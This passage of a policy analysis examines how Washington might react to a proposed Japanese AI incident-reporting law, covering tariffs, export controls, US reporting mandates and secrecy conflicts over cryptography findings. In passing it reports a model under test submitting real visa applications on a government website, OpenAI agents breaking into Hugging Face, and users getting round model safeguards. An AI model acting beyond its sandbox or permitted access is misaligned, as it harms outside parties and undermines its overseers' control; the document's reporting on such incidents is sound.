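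That comparison explains why Tokyo would take a threat seriously. It also shows that a tariff would be a disproportionate response to a fine of 100 million yen, especially when the US government wants the Japanese investment to continue. A threat to reopen the car tariff is more believable as part of a larger trade dispute.

The US government also has power over the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred users outside the United States from Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, according to *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (高, 2026). The department said people could get round the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, offline. The dispute ended when the company agreed to block attempts to unlock restricted functions and pass those requests to a weaker model. Later that month OpenAI,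 at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners whom officials had approved one by one.

Neither decision was aimed at Japan, but the US government could use the same power to press Tokyo. Japanese banks that rely on an American model to find weaknesses in their software would lose access to it despite having done nothing wrong. The American developer would lose revenue, and Japanese customers would have a reason to try Chinese open-weight models, which the US government does not want. Cutting off access is therefore a more plausible response to a security scare than to a Japanese fine.

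The US and Japanese governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The deal, which is not legally binding, commits them to promote AI policies that favour innovation and to support exports of American and Japanese AI technology. US officials could cite those aims to oppose a Japanese order that would be expensive to follow. Japanese officials could cite the deal's call for the two countries' AI institutes to work more closely on measuring and evaluating models.

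The reported bill does fairly well on the test in the February 2025 memorandum. A fine of 100 million yen does not transfer significant funds, and a company could avoid it by answering. Its criteria do not single out American companies. The bill is weakest on intellectual property, because a badly drafted reporting power could make a developer reveal its model's workings to officials who also want to support Japanese competitors.

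The drafters face a difficult choice between a surcharge based on sales in Japan and the low fixed fine. The surcharge would give a large developer a stronger reason to obey and would address Japanese companies' fear of carrying the burden alone, but it would also look much more like the European penalties that Trump has attacked. The fixed fine is a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, but it gives the US government little to complain about.

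### Reasons to expect a milder response

In autumn 2026 the US government began to demand incident reports itself. The first step was a voluntary accord with AI companies, which the White House presented on 29 September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

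Ten days later the tone was much sharper. Anthropic had told the government that a model under test had sent visa applications to the State Department through its public website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

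The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, responded on 9 October with a statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement requires AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state police and put safeguards in place. The task force called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

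The statement names no penalty and no means of enforcement, as Curi and colleagues noted. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the task force has no statutory authority. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, still described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The United States thus has something close to the duty to cooperate that Japan has had since 2025, which carries no legal penalty. An American company may have more reason to obey, because its government is also a large customer and can restrict its exports.

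The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). At the meeting, the task force started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends on 12 February 2027, by which time the Diet may already have the Japanese bill. The day after the meeting, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, Hoefer reported.

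Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes how, in November, the task force tried to encourage reporting by urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. US agencies could not extend that protection to reports filed in Japan, so a developer might report freely to the US government but have its lawyers closely review anything it sends to Japan.

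US officials will find it harder to object to the Japanese bill in principle because they have told the same companies to report the same sort of event. They could still object to particular orders. The October statement calls for openness towards "the entities involved and the public", which would include a Japanese hospital if an American model had entered its computers. But it does not mention foreign governments, and it calls for help only for affected organisations and "harmed Americans".

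The US response to EU regulation is a useful precedent for Japan. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, while officials in California, the company's home state, said the incident fell below their threshold for a mandatory report. There is no public sign that the US government tried to stop OpenAI from notifying the EU. The formal EU investigations expected in December 2026 would be a harder test of US restraint, because they could end in large fines. If the administration responds to the investigations with tariffs, Japan will have reason to expect at least a warning.

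Trump's response is hard to predict from his statements on AI regulation. When he announced the task force, he said he would not allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The working group's summary draft had appeared in Tokyo the day before, though nothing suggests that he had it in mind.

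A law that requires safeguards and reports but not a licence could count as either a guardrail or robust regulation. Other parts of the administration seem to prefer guardrails. The Justice Department said on 3 December that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct under existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

Congress may move further towards the Japanese position. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *美國AI監管政策拉鋸戰開打* that the draft would make large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Independent auditors would check the developers twice a year. Developers that broke the safety rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, so one day's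 fine could exceed the maximum reported for Japan.

The draft's fourth chapter emphasises coordination with allies, according to another 商傳媒 report, *美國AI監管迎雙軌制*. A commission of House Democrats did not support the draft as written, and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, feared it might not protect innovation enough.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. A federal reporting law would give Japan a model to copy and reduce the companies' complaints about conflicting rules. Until Congress passes one, the new majority can hold hearings and criticise a tariff threat, but the Trade Representative can open a Section 301 investigation without congressional approval.

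Technical staff in the two countries may keep cooperating even if their politicians disagree. Japan AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to an international network of AI institutes that has run joint tests of models. Officials who already compare methods can agree on a common form for reporting incidents more easily than trade negotiators can. However, the American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, and it could share a developer's confidential results with the Japanese government only if the agreement allowed it or the developer consented.

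US officials would most likely respond privately, probably by asking Tokyo to protect trade secrets, accept reports written for other governments and apply the law to Chinese developers too. The drafters already want much of this, so Japan could agree without giving up the power to demand information. The US is unlikely to impose tariffs over the bill as the press describes it. Tariffs would become more likely if Japan added a large sales-based surcharge, ordered a developer to withdraw a profitable product or let confidential information leak. The AI law could also become a bargaining chip in a wider trade dispute.

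### When Washington wants secrecy and Tokyo wants a report

A conflict could also arise even if the US government does not object to the Japanese law. A developer might discover something so dangerous that the US government asks it to tell nobody, while Japanese officials demand that it tell them.

There is a partial precedent from the end of 2026. The US National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government communications, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). It wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

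On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Japan has an interest in such findings because its banks and ministries use many of the same encryption methods as American ones. If one of the weaknesses affected the digital signatures that Japanese banks use to approve transfers, the banks would want to replace the method before criminals found the flaw. The NSA might want time to protect American systems first, or fear that telling more people would make a leak more likely.

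Under the summary draft, the developer would probably not have to volunteer the finding, because nobody would have used the weakness yet. But officials in Tokyo could read about the research in the newspaper and demand to know whether it affected Japanese systems. The developer could answer that it saw no immediate threat, but officials could not judge that answer without knowing more about the weakness.

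The developer's options would then depend on whether the US government had made a request or given an order. After a request, the company could still answer Tokyo, but doing so would strain its relations with a US agency it may need. The government could issue a binding order through a contract that gives the company access to classified information, or through export controls on the technical details. US export rules on hacking tools exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, but the Commerce Department showed in June that it can impose new restrictions quickly.

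If the two governments issued conflicting binding orders, the company would almost certainly obey the American one. A wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. The reported Japanese penalties are one year in prison and a fine of about $628,000, and Japan could hardly imprison anyone who stayed in California. A higher Japanese fine would not change the choice much and would mainly punish the company for a decision made by the US government.

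The bill could reduce this problem by punishing only refusals that lack a legitimate reason, as other Japanese statutes do. A foreign secrecy order could count as a legitimate reason if the developer disclosed that the order existed and gave the Japanese government any information it could still share. A request from an American agency should carry less weight, because companies could otherwise use informal conversations with US officials to avoid awkward questions from Japan.

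The most sensitive findings are better passed from one government to the other. The United States and Japan have had an agreement on protecting classified military information since 2007. In May 2025 Japan also brought into force a security clearance system for sensitive economic information, including information about threats to critical infrastructure. The NSA could give cleared Japanese officials enough detail to protect the banks, and the developer would not have to choose between two authorities. Japan would still depend on the US government's willingness to share, rather than the company's.

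The US government has so far built its arrangements mainly around domestic needs. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and American providers of essential services share flaws that AI has found and coordinate their responses. A Japanese bank that runs the same software as an American one might learn of a flaw only when the fix became public. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, so a few days' notice would help the bank a great deal.

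The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, withholding a weakness from an ally for long gives little protection, because someone else may find it with another model.

The conflict would arise less often over incidents than over discoveries. After an attack on a Japanese hospital, the victim already knows that something happened, and the US task force tells companies to be open with those affected. A discovery is still secret, and its value to an attacker may depend on it staying secret. If Japan extends its reporting duty to near misses and dangerous test results, it will learn of threats earlier but will also ask for more of the information that the US government most wants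 to control.
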